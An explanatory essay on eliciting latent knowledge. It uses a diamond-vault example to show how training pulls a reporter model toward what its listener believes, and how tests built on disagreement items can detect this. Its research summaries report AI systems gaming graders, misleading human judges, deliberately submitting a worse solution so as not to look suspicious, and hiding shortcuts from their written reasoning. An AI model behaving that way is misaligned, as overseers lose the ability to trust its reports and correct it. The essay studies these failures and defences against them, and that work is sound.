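The vault's owner can rate a report only against the footage, so the same report on the same footage will get the same rating whether the predictor represents a real diamond or a fake. Ratings made without access to what the predictor represents therefore cannot distinguish direct translation from accommodation. If the predictor represents a swap, a faithful report will say that the diamond is gone, and the owner will probably rate it lower for contradicting the footage. Developers who train on such ratings will then reward reports that match the footage over faithful ones.

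Adding more raters wouldn't help. If a hundred people watched the same perfect fake, almost all of them would say the diamond was there, but their agreement would be no evidence of what the predictor represented.

If the engineers do know what the predictor represents in some test cases and can tell the raters, having several raters is useful because some of their disagreement will cancel out. The error counts from Gile's 28 reading interpreters averaged 6.9, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 6.8. If raters work independently, their average count will typically be off by the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. That is about 4.8 errors with two raters, which is large compared with an average of 6.9, and about 1.7 with sixteen.

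Telling raters what to count is an easier way to reduce the disagreement. Gile thinks precise criteria would probably help, but warns that they could make the results less valid. For example, a rule that counted every missing word would make raters more consistent but penalise good interpreters. For the vault, the engineers could define errors of claim, confidence and attribution. A report might fail if it gives the wrong location for the diamond, changes the predictor's probability by more than 0.1, or presents the reporter's own opinion as the predictor's. Two raters could still disagree about whether "probably gone" fairly conveys 0.9, so the engineers would need to settle that in advance too.

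Software might eventually replace some of the raters. Wang and Wang describe growing interest in using language models to assess interpreting automatically, and they tested methods that compare the interpretation directly with the source speech. An interpreter's source speech can be recorded for the software, but to assess a reporter this way, somebody would first have to decode the activations that serve as its source.

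### Failures that listeners do notice

Listeners can notice some failures of fidelity. They can recognise a report that contradicts itself without knowing anything about the source, and comparing several reports gives them more chances to find contradictions. They can also notice that something is missing, as the obstetrics resident did when she talked at length and the interpreter said very little. Experience may help too. In Moser's survey, experienced users ranked a match in content well ahead of everything else, though the survey doesn't show that they were better at detecting a mismatch.

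However, listeners may blame the wrong party for the flaws they notice. In a small study that Kurz cites, ten Japanese listeners heard recordings of student interpreters and criticised the interpreters for being obscure, but never suggested that the speaker might have been. Similarly, an owner could reject a faithful report as confused when the confusion was in the predictor's own beliefs. A human simulator would be less likely to arouse suspicion, because its answers would be about as coherent as an ordinary person's beliefs.

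Listeners can also discover a bad report through later events. If an interpreter tells a doctor that a patient has no allergies, and the patient then reacts to a common drug, the doctor has good reason to ask again. The owner could have a jeweller examine the diamond to check whether the report was true, but the thief might have left the country by then. The examination also wouldn't show whether the report was faithful. If the jeweller finds a fake after the reporter said the diamond was safe, the mistake could be the predictor's rather than the reporter's.

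## When training moves a reporter towards the listener's beliefs

Drift is a shift in a reporter's answers away from the predictor's beliefs and towards the beliefs that the reporter expects its listener to hold. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training pushes a reporter towards whatever scores better, and the people who set the scores can't read the predictor's activations. The push towards the listener's beliefs is stronger when labels contain mistakes, every label fits both a direct translator and a human simulator, the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, or the reward depends on a judge's approval.

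### Wrong labels

Suppose engineers train a reporter on 10,000 questions about whether the diamond is safe. People supply the labels, and 200 of the labels (2%) are wrong. In each of those cases, a thief took the diamond and fooled the labeller, but the predictor represents the theft. Whichever kind of reporter the engineers get, it assigns a probability of 0.99 to one answer and 0.01 to the other.

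Supervised fine-tuning scores each answer with a loss, a number that training is designed to minimize. The usual loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter assigned to the label. The loss is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, when that probability is 0.99, and −ln(0.01), or about 4.61 nats, when it is 0.01.

On the 9,800 correct labels, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and lose the same amount. On each of the other 200, the translator answers "stolen" and loses 4.61 nats, while the simulator repeats the labeller's mistake and loses 0.01. The translator's extra loss is

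200 × (4.605 − 0.010) ≈ 919 nats

Engineers who want the translator need something else in the training to favour it by more than 919 nats.

To get a sense of the size, suppose that training prefers reporters with short descriptions, and that each bit of description costs ln(2), or about 0.69 nats. The translator's description would then have to be about 1,326 bits shorter than the simulator's. That is only 166 characters of plain text, which sounds easy enough. But with a million labels and the same error rate, the extra loss grows to about 91,900 nats, and the translator's description is no shorter than before. More labels of the same quality make the problem worse unless the engineers strengthen the preference for short descriptions to match. (Real training doesn't measure description length this neatly, so the figures only show how the two quantities compare.)

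The translator can't match the simulator's loss by lowering its confidence. At a confidence of 0.98, the true share of correct labels, its loss would still be about 880 nats higher, and its reports would be less confident than the predictor.

All this assumes that the simulator can predict the labellers' mistakes. If labellers sometimes press the wrong key at random, no reporter can predict which labels will be wrong, so the translator and the simulator both lose 4.61 nats on each wrong label. If only 50 of the 200 mistakes were predictable, the translator's extra loss would be about 230 nats.

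Training can also move a reporter towards the listener's beliefs on a single topic. Suppose all 200 thieves hid the empty pedestal behind the same kind of mirror. A reporter could translate honestly in general but answer "safe" whenever the predictor represents that mirror. This one exception would lower its loss by the full 919 nats, and tests that didn't involve mirrors wouldn't reveal it.

Real models do not copy every mistake in their labels. Harris and colleagues discuss experiments from 2023 in which strong models learned from the labels of weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weak models' errors without seeing the right answers, and they did better still after some unsupervised training related to the task. But they copied other errors. Harris and colleagues think models copy errors that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, because learning the rule greatly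 reduces the loss. A reporter that mirrors its listener's beliefs follows such a rule. The experiments are only indirect evidence about drift towards the listener's beliefs, though, because the strong models were answering questions themselves, not reporting another model's beliefs.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about labels. They argue that if 10,000 labels are enough to train a reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, because the data would then probably contain no errors. They warn that some ways of learning from less data could backfire. For instance, a reporter that shares parts with the predictor may learn faster, but it may also learn to imitate people more easily.

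They would also change the loss to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that the reporter isn't penalised for trivial differences from the labeller's answer. This wouldn't help with the mirror, because the labellers who missed those thefts were confident. For such cases they suggest training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and letting the labeller decline to answer. Engineers could also look for the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour on confusing cases, then recheck or discard them. I expect that to work better for a handful of unrelated mistakes than for 200 that all follow one pattern.

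Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI alignment since the early 2000s, takes label errors more seriously than Christiano and colleagues do. As they summarise his argument, the best possible predictor of a person's labels always has to take that person into account, so a powerful enough AI will model the labeller. They treat label errors as secondary mainly because perfect labels could still produce a human simulator.

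### When every label is right

When the labels are correct, the 919-nat difference disappears, and the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss on every question. Something other than the labels therefore determines which of them training produces.

In earlier cases like this, where two rules fit the training data equally well, systems have learned the unintended one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. Neither system was a reporter, but both show that training can produce a system that follows an easier rule that happens to fit the data.

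If a human simulator and a direct translator do equally well in training, engineers can try to favour the translator by adding a penalty to the loss. Christiano and colleagues analyse several penalties theoretically, looking for one that must raise the simulator's loss but that the translator can avoid.

The first is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think the world works, plus a way of reasoning with it. A direct translator needs only a way to identify each human concept in the predictor. Engineers could widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for each question. A reporter trained only to report where the diamond is would need very few concepts to translate, but would still need most of the human model to simulate.

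The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which stays the same size however large the predictor gets. The translator's complexity can keep growing, because it has to find "diamond" in an increasingly complex system. Eventually simulation becomes simpler than translation, even for a single question.

The simulator may not need to build its model of people from scratch. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs to model human behaviour, and the reporter may be able to reuse that part. This seems especially likely for a chatbot, since its underlying model learned from so much human writing. Christiano and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this reuse, because a reporter that couldn't reuse the predictor's model of people could still learn its own.

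A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the translator for a different reason. The predictor has already worked out what is happening in the vault, so a translator can look up the answer, while a simulator has to work out from the footage what a person would conclude.

A large enough predictor can cancel this advantage too. Suppose, to use invented figures, that simulating a person's reasoning takes a billion steps, and that translation has to check one in every thousand of the predictor's nodes, at one step each. If the predictor has ten billion nodes, translation takes ten million steps and is a hundred times faster than simulation. If it has ten trillion, translation takes ten billion steps and is ten times slower.

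Christiano and colleagues have more hope for this penalty than for the one on complexity. A simulator that has to solve hard enough inference problems will lose its speed advantage. But the engineers need training questions that are hard to answer from the footage, easy for someone who knows what happened, and labelled correctly, and these are difficult to find. The simulator couldn't decode an encrypted message, for example, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so the translator would have nothing to report. The researchers couldn't rule out that somebody will find enough suitable questions.

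The third penalty discourages reporters from using variables that the predictor computes late, such as the forecast footage that a human simulator needs. It counts all the computation that went into the activations the reporter reads. This is similar to attaching a reporter to every layer of the network and preferring the earliest one that works. The penalty must also count the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

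The counterexample here is the early-stopping reporter, which stops computing once it has established that the owner will be satisfied. If each further node takes a lot of computation, even a small chance of skipping the rest can justify a long search for such a shortcut.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to exploit the fact that a translator fits only one predictor. The translator might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, a check that would be meaningless in any other network. A human simulator uses only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors should therefore favour the translator. But a simulator could memorise a description of its own predictor and output nonsense when paired with any other. It would have little to memorise if the predictor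 is easy to describe, as a model built from a few laws of physics might be, even if that model tracks a huge number of atoms.

These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail for some possible predictor, which is what the researchers set out to check. They don't show that a real reporter would turn out badly. A penalty that fails only for predictors far larger than anyone has built could be quite useful until predictors that large exist.

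### When the predictor's concepts are far from ours

How soon the penalties fail depends on how hard the predictor is to translate. Christiano and colleagues work through this in a version of the Game of Life where the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. People therefore think in terms of objects, and know, for example, that one kind has a size of five and moves diagonally.

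To report where an object is, a translator has to specify exactly which pattern of cells counts as that object. A 3-by-3 pattern takes nine bits to write down. If the objects people care about were 1,000 cells across, a pattern could take up to a million bits. A human simulator needs only rules like "it moves diagonally", which would be hardly any longer for the larger objects.

At 0.69 nats per bit, a million bits is about 690,000 nats. The engineers added a complexity penalty to outweigh the 919 nats from wrong labels, but the penalty would then add to the effect of those labels.

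The example is artificial, and the researchers say the physical world could not supply ever deeper layers of detail. But concepts can also be distant because they are too general. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without representing what any individual person wants. Translating its knowledge into an answer about whether a particular person was happy would be complicated, and it might be much easier to learn to guess well what people would say.

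Teaching people the predictor's concepts would help, because they could then correctly label cases they now get wrong. But it might be very expensive. The researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with a system that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train, in which case the labellers would always be some way behind the predictor.

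Results from present models are more encouraging, at least for simple facts. Harris and colleagues cite work from 2022 that found directions in a model's activations that track whether a statement is true. Reading such a direction takes one weighted sum, which is about as little computation as a translation could need. But researchers can confirm results like this only on statements whose truth they already know, and the vault's owner needs a translation for the cases where people don't know.

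Translation need not take too much compute, even when the predictor's concepts are very different from a human's. A translator could be a thousand times simpler than a huge predictor, and so add almost nothing to the compute needed for training. But the human simulator might be simpler still, in which case training could favor it over the translator.

### When a judge gives the reward

Labels stay fixed while a reporter learns from them, so it can only copy mistakes that people have already made. In reinforcement learning, if a particular phrasing leads the judge to accept a false answer, training will make that phrasing more common, even if the judge would never have made the mistake unprompted.

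*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found this happening with human judges. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at answering questions about long texts or solving programming problems. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

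The models in that study are now old, and the study looked at their ordinary answers. A model that argues well for a wrong answer may believe it, in which case the model is honestly mistaken. The experiment therefore shows that an answer can win approval without being correct, but leaves open whether the models' answers differed from their beliefs.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, gets closer by measuring belief as well. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The researchers estimated a model's belief from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, then compared the belief with what the model told a user. Their index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the two. A model whose claims always follow its beliefs scores 0, and one whose claims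 have nothing to do with them scores 1. (So does a consistent liar score 0, since the index ignores the direction of the correlation.)

Training on human feedback raised the index. In one task, an assistant advised shoppers who wanted a product with a certain feature. After training, it more often claimed that a product had the feature when the product lacked it or when nobody could tell.

The assistant's claims drifted away from its beliefs and towards what a customer would like to hear. However, this drift was in a model's ordinary answers, since nobody had trained the assistant to report its beliefs. The measure of belief is also imperfect, because multiple-choice answers and sales talk are both outputs of the model, and training could have changed both.

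Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, asked whether models learn to follow whatever their judge prefers. They used checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which included reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

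| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns grew from 16 points to 78. As in the belief-change test for speakers, the task stays the same and only the model's idea of its judge changes.

To check whether later checkpoints simply take more notice of any document, the researchers used preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the checkpoints' preference between them changed comparatively little during training.

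Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because finding out what the grader rewards is a strategy that works almost everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework should make it possible to test such arguments.

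The experiment measures what models do and involves no reporter. It also concerns what the grader *wants*, whereas drift concerns what the listener *believes*. When a judge rewards reports that sound right, it wants reports that match its beliefs. A reporter that cared about the judge's approval would then have a reason to work out what the judge believes, and would be honest mainly where it expected the judge to know the truth.

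Højmark and colleagues mention a case in which a model did consider what a checker would believe. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model, a model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

An accident at Google is the closest example here to drift in a reporter. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts to get its reward. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the written reasoning.

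Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

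Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalising what the model disclosed made it disclose less. The result comes from one small run, separate from any model that Google released, and at the end the model still mentioned most shortcuts. Written reasoning also differs from a report, since it is mainly meant to help the model solve the problem, but people were relying on it as a report.

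### Rewarding the report separately

If a single reward covers both the task and the model's account of it, a model that has cheated has an incentive to hide it. OpenAI's confession training, published in December 2025, removes that incentive by rewarding the confession separately, so admitting to something never lowers the reward for the main answer. A model that has cheated on a test gets additional reward for admitting it.

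OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all cases, the proportion of its misbehaviour that the model hid depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI also found that training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, so the model must have been fairly willing to confess beforehand.

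This is the only experiment discussed here that trains something like a reporter, and its results are encouraging for models' reports of their own conduct. A judge can often check such a report because the transcript shows what the model did. OpenAI's argument holds only if admitting misconduct is the easiest way to earn the honesty reward, which is plausible when the judge can see the evidence.

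The vault's owner can't see the evidence. Suppose the engineers gave the reporter a reward for honesty that was entirely separate from the reward for guarding the diamond. The judge of honesty would still have only the footage, and so would still mark down a faithful report of a perfect swap. Separating the rewards removes a motive for covering up, but it gives the judge no new information. It also doesn't address wrong labels or distant concepts, and it can't get a model to confess to a mistake that it doesn't know it has made.

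### Telling the model who is judging

Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, trains a model with flawed judges and includes a description of the judge and its flaws with each training example. When people later use the model, they describe a better judge than any used in training, hoping the model will behave as that judge would want.

The mechanism is easy to follow in their experiment with one-digit additions, where the model judges a user's answer. The reward depends on the judge's suggestibility, *s*. Leaving aside two technical adjustments, it is:

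| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When *s* is 0.6, the reward is 0.6 for agreeing with a wrong answer and 1 for disagreeing, so honesty gets the higher reward. When *s* is 1.4, agreeing gets the higher reward.

A model that isn't told *s* can only use its average value. If the values are spread evenly, that average is 1, and agreeing with a wrong answer earns as much as rejecting it. Agreeing with a right answer earns more than 1, and rejecting it earns nothing. So saying "correct" earns more on average whenever the model has any doubt about the sum, and earns no less when it has none. A model that knows *s* can learn to agree with suggestible judges and tell the others the truth.

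For each version, Harris and colleagues trained nine models that differed only in their random starting points. They then described a judge with no suggestibility.

| What the model saw in training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two different outcomes. Six of the nine models learned to use the descriptions, while three kept agreeing with users about as much as before. If those three stayed near 48%, the other six must have averaged about 8%. Anyone using a method that fails in a third of runs would need a way to identify the failed runs, though this is easy when the task is arithmetic.

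The trained models also wrongly agreed more often when the judge was described as more suggestible. Because the sums stayed the same, the models that did this could evidently do the arithmetic and were adapting their answers to the judge.

In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on political articles labelled with their progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. An AI grader found 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction.

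Both experiments concern ordinary answers, although Harris and colleagues present the method as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge. The arithmetic experiment is also easier than the vault because half the range of *s* in training already rewarded honesty about wrong answers, so the model only had to continue a pattern. In the vault, no judge in training can recognise a perfect swap, regardless of the description.

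Evaluation-Conditioned Training also teaches a model to make its honesty depend on what it thinks the judge rewards, which Højmark and colleagues consider a danger. The method then describes the judge to the model as excellent, and this works as long as the model believes the description. Højmark and colleagues chose to fine-tune their models on documents partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test, and they give examples of models doing so. A reporter that doubted the description might go back to pleasing the judge it thought it really had.

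Even a reporter that believed the description of the judge would have to guess what it meant. If both reporters were told that the judge "knows everything about the vault", a direct translator would report the swap. A best-inference reporter might work out what a very well-informed person would conclude from the footage, and answer that the diamond is safe. Both would have received full marks from every judge in training.

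## Tests on questions where the model and the listener disagree

A direct translator and a human simulator can both get perfect scores in training because they give the same answers to the training questions. To tell them apart, testers need disagreement items, which are questions where the testers know that the predictor believes one thing and the listener believes another.

### Building the test

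Testers first find out what the predictor believes, without using the reporter. The true answer isn't a safe substitute, because the predictor may be wrong. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes many truth probes because researchers train them on correct labels and then treat the results as what the model knows.

If the predictor is a chatbot, testers can question it under neutral conditions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five replies to each question and calls a consistent answer the model's "default belief". It then discards any question the model gets wrong, but testers of a reporter should keep those questions.

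A model's accuracy can depend on the form of the question. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), models fine-tuned on facts about invented people correctly answered more than 80% of open questions but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would give 50%. Testers who plan to use yes-or-no questions should therefore measure the model's belief with yes-or-no questions too.

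They should also measure it before the listener has said anything to the predictor. For *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a truth probe on a model's first answer, froze the probe, and watched it after the user spoke again. In one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept. If a listener's opinion has changed the predictor's own belief, a reporter that agrees with the listener may be perfectly faithful. (A predictor that only forecasts video can't answer questions at all, so testers would have to infer its beliefs from its forecasts.)

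Next, the testers find out what the listener believes. They could show the footage and the plan to people like the vault's owner, and ask for their answer and how confident they are before anyone hears a report. These people should resemble the ones who will rely on the reporter, because a security engineer might spot a swap that the owner would miss.

The testers then select questions on which the predictor and the listener are confident of opposite answers. If the predictor always represents the diamond as stolen and the owner always believes it is safe, a reporter that answers "stolen" to every question will get a perfect score. The test therefore also needs cases where the owner believes the diamond was stolen but the predictor represents it as safe, such as when the pedestal is empty because the diamond is in a compartment underneath.

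The reporter's training data must not include these items or close variants of them. If engineers train it on half of the thefts that use a mirror and test it on the other half, it may pass by learning a rule about mirrors. Testing twenty versions of a reporter and keeping the one with the best score causes a milder form of the same problem, because the test items were then used to select the reporter. Testing the selected version on new items would give a fairer score.

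Finally, the testers score the reporter on disagreement items separately from the rest.

### Why the overall score hides drift

Suppose a reporter answers yes-or-no questions and matches the predictor on 95% of agreement items, where the predictor and the listener believe the same thing, but on only 30% of disagreement items. If 5% of ordinary questions are disagreement items, its overall score is

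0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 30% = 91.75%

A reporter without drift would match the predictor on 95% of both kinds of question and score 95% overall. The difference is only 3.25 points, which an engineer could easily attribute to a few hard questions.

The comparison is worse if the listener's answers are used as the answer key, because the drifting reporter then scores higher than the reporter without drift. On a yes-or-no question where the predictor and the listener disagree, a reporter that doesn't match the predictor must match the listener. The drifting reporter therefore agrees with the listener on 70% of these questions, and the reporter without drift on 5%.

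| Scored against | Reporter with drift | Reporter without drift |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's beliefs | 91.75% | 95% |
| The listener's beliefs | 93.75% | 90.5% |

An engineer who used the listener's answers as the key would choose the wrong reporter.

Even if disagreement items are harder, a reporter that guessed on all of them would match the predictor about half the time. The 30% score is well below that, which suggests that the reporter is biased towards the listener's answer. If the reporter translates on some of these items and simulates the listener on the rest, and does each with 95% reliability, a score of 30% means it translates on about 28% of them.

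A test of 200 ordinary questions would contain only about ten on which the model and the listener disagree, so testers have to search for more. With a hundred such questions, the 30% figure would typically vary by four or five points by chance, which is small compared with the 65-point gap between the two reporters.

Small errors in measuring the predictor's belief can make an accurate translator appear much less accurate. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary questions involve real disagreements and the testers get the predictor's belief wrong 2% of the time, they will find 49 of the 50 but also mistake 19 of the 950 agreements for disagreements. A perfect direct translator would then appear to fail 19 of the 68 selected items and score 72%. The testers could measure each belief again by an unrelated method and keep only the items where both measurements show a disagreement. If the two methods err independently,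 that would leave about 48 real disagreements and, on average, less than one false one.

### Adding the reporter's own knowledge

A reporter that often gives the listener's answer may not be following the listener. It may be answering from its own knowledge, which happens to agree with the listener's. To tell these apart, the testers also need to know what the reporter would answer without access to the predictor, which they can find out by asking it the same questions with no activations. (This is easiest with a separate verbalizer. A reporter that shares most of its parts with the predictor has little knowledge of its own to measure.)

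With three sources and yes-or-no answers, either all three agree or one is the odd one out. The vault can supply each case:

- **Only the predictor differs.** It mistakes a cleaning robot for a thief. The owner recognises the robot, and the reporter has read its manual.
- **Only the listener differs.** The owner sees a perfect fake and believes the diamond is safe. The predictor represents the swap, and the reporter has read that a gang is swapping diamonds in vaults of this type.
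- **Only the reporter's own knowledge differs.** The reporter has read an old news story about the diamond's theft but not the one about its recovery. The predictor and the owner both have it safely on its pedestal.

The table shows how often a reporter would match the predictor if it always followed a single source.

| Source the reporter follows | Only the predictor differs | Only the listener differs | Only own knowledge differs |
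|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The listener | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Its own knowledge | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each row is different, so the answers identify the source, and they can also show how often a reporter uses each source if it mixes them. Suppose a reporter matches the predictor on 30% of the items where only the predictor differs, 40% where only the listener differs, and 90% where only the reporter's own knowledge differs. It follows the predictor 30% of the time, because no other source gives the predictor's answer on the first set of items. On the second set, its own knowledge also gives that answer, so it must follow its own knowledge 10% of the time to reach 40%. On the third set, the listener also gives that answer, so it must follow the listener 60% of the time to reach 90%.

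These shares add up to 100%, as they should if the reporter uses the same mixture throughout, but shares won't always do so. A reporter that gives whichever answer two sources support would score 0%, 100% and 100%. The same calculation would then imply that it always follows the listener and also always follows its own knowledge. That is impossible, so the testers would know that no fixed mixture explains its answers.

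### Models that make mistakes for Bob

An early experiment with this design built the disagreement into the model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make the systematic mistakes described earlier when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers wrote Bob's rule, so they knew his answer to every question.

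They then trained probes on Alice's prompts. For Alice, the correct answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, helps show which it learned. In the hardest version of the test, a probe trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions is tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

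Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on his own answers averaged 0.53. A probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions averaged 0.87 on her hard ones. The best method for training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones averaged 0.79, which is the 75% recovery mentioned earlier. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the probe recovered 89% of the gap.

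Mallen and colleagues also tried raising an alarm instead of extracting the answer. They recorded normal probe readings on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The vault's owner couldn't use such an alarm to find the diamond, but it could warn the owner not to rely on the answer.

In one of the twelve sets, the disagreement was too weak to distinguish well between a probe that followed Alice and one that followed Bob. The questions in this set were about whether a city was the capital of its region, and Bob was supposed to choose the most populous city. Fine-tuning barely taught the models this mistake. On the hard questions, the probe that followed Bob scored 0.89 and the one that followed Alice scored 0.93.

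Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on Mamba, which has a different architecture from the transformers behind most chatbots. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again did well on Bob's hard ones, with AUROCs above 0.70.

These results are encouraging, but the probes learned from correct labels and nobody rewarded them for agreeing with Bob, so they never faced the pressure that produces drift.

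### Successors to the quirky models

Later experiments are less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods meant for tasks that people can't label. Some use no labels, and others use labels only from an easier task, such as comparing the sizes of numbers. The task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

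Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the character's opinion was present. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than two. A general sensitivity to irrelevant differences therefore doesn't fully explain the drop. A person's opinion is apparently so prominent in the model's activations that a method meant to detect truth can detect agreement with that opinion instead.

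The ten-point loss probably understates the problem, because the character backs the right solution about half the time, and a method that follows the character will do better on those problems. Separately scoring the problems where the character is wrong would show the effect more clearly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to compare with. Their maths experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

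Research on lie detection has had trouble with its first step, establishing what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may only have learned to repeat the sentence. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had built for lie-detection experiments and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

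The researchers trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check. One believes that the user is a woman. It denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. It also mentions the belief in its written reasoning, and the researchers kept only conversations where the reasoning showed clear signs of the belief.

Lie detectors that used activations or answer probabilities did badly on the 13 trained models. Their median balanced accuracy, which counts lies and honest answers equally, was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only instructed to lie. Badly placed cut-off points explain part of the drop, since the detectors still had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75. A judge that could read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected conversations in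 which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

Experimenters created the disagreements in all these models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes instead using Chinese models that censor some of what they know, so no experimenter has to plant the hidden knowledge. The drawback is that testers have to work out what each model knows, whereas Mallen and colleagues could determine it from their own rule.

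### Removing the source

A simple control for own-knowledge substitution is to withhold the predictor's activations and see whether the score falls. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, with questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. For example, the predictor reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer receives the resulting activations and must name the country's currency. For the control, the same kind of model gets the text and the question but no activations.

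| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer fine-tuned on questions about activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Unmodified model with an activation inserted | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Model given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbalizers did no better on average than a model that had never seen the activations. (The fine-tuned Llama verbalizer did beat the control on two of the six kinds of fact, both about athletes.)

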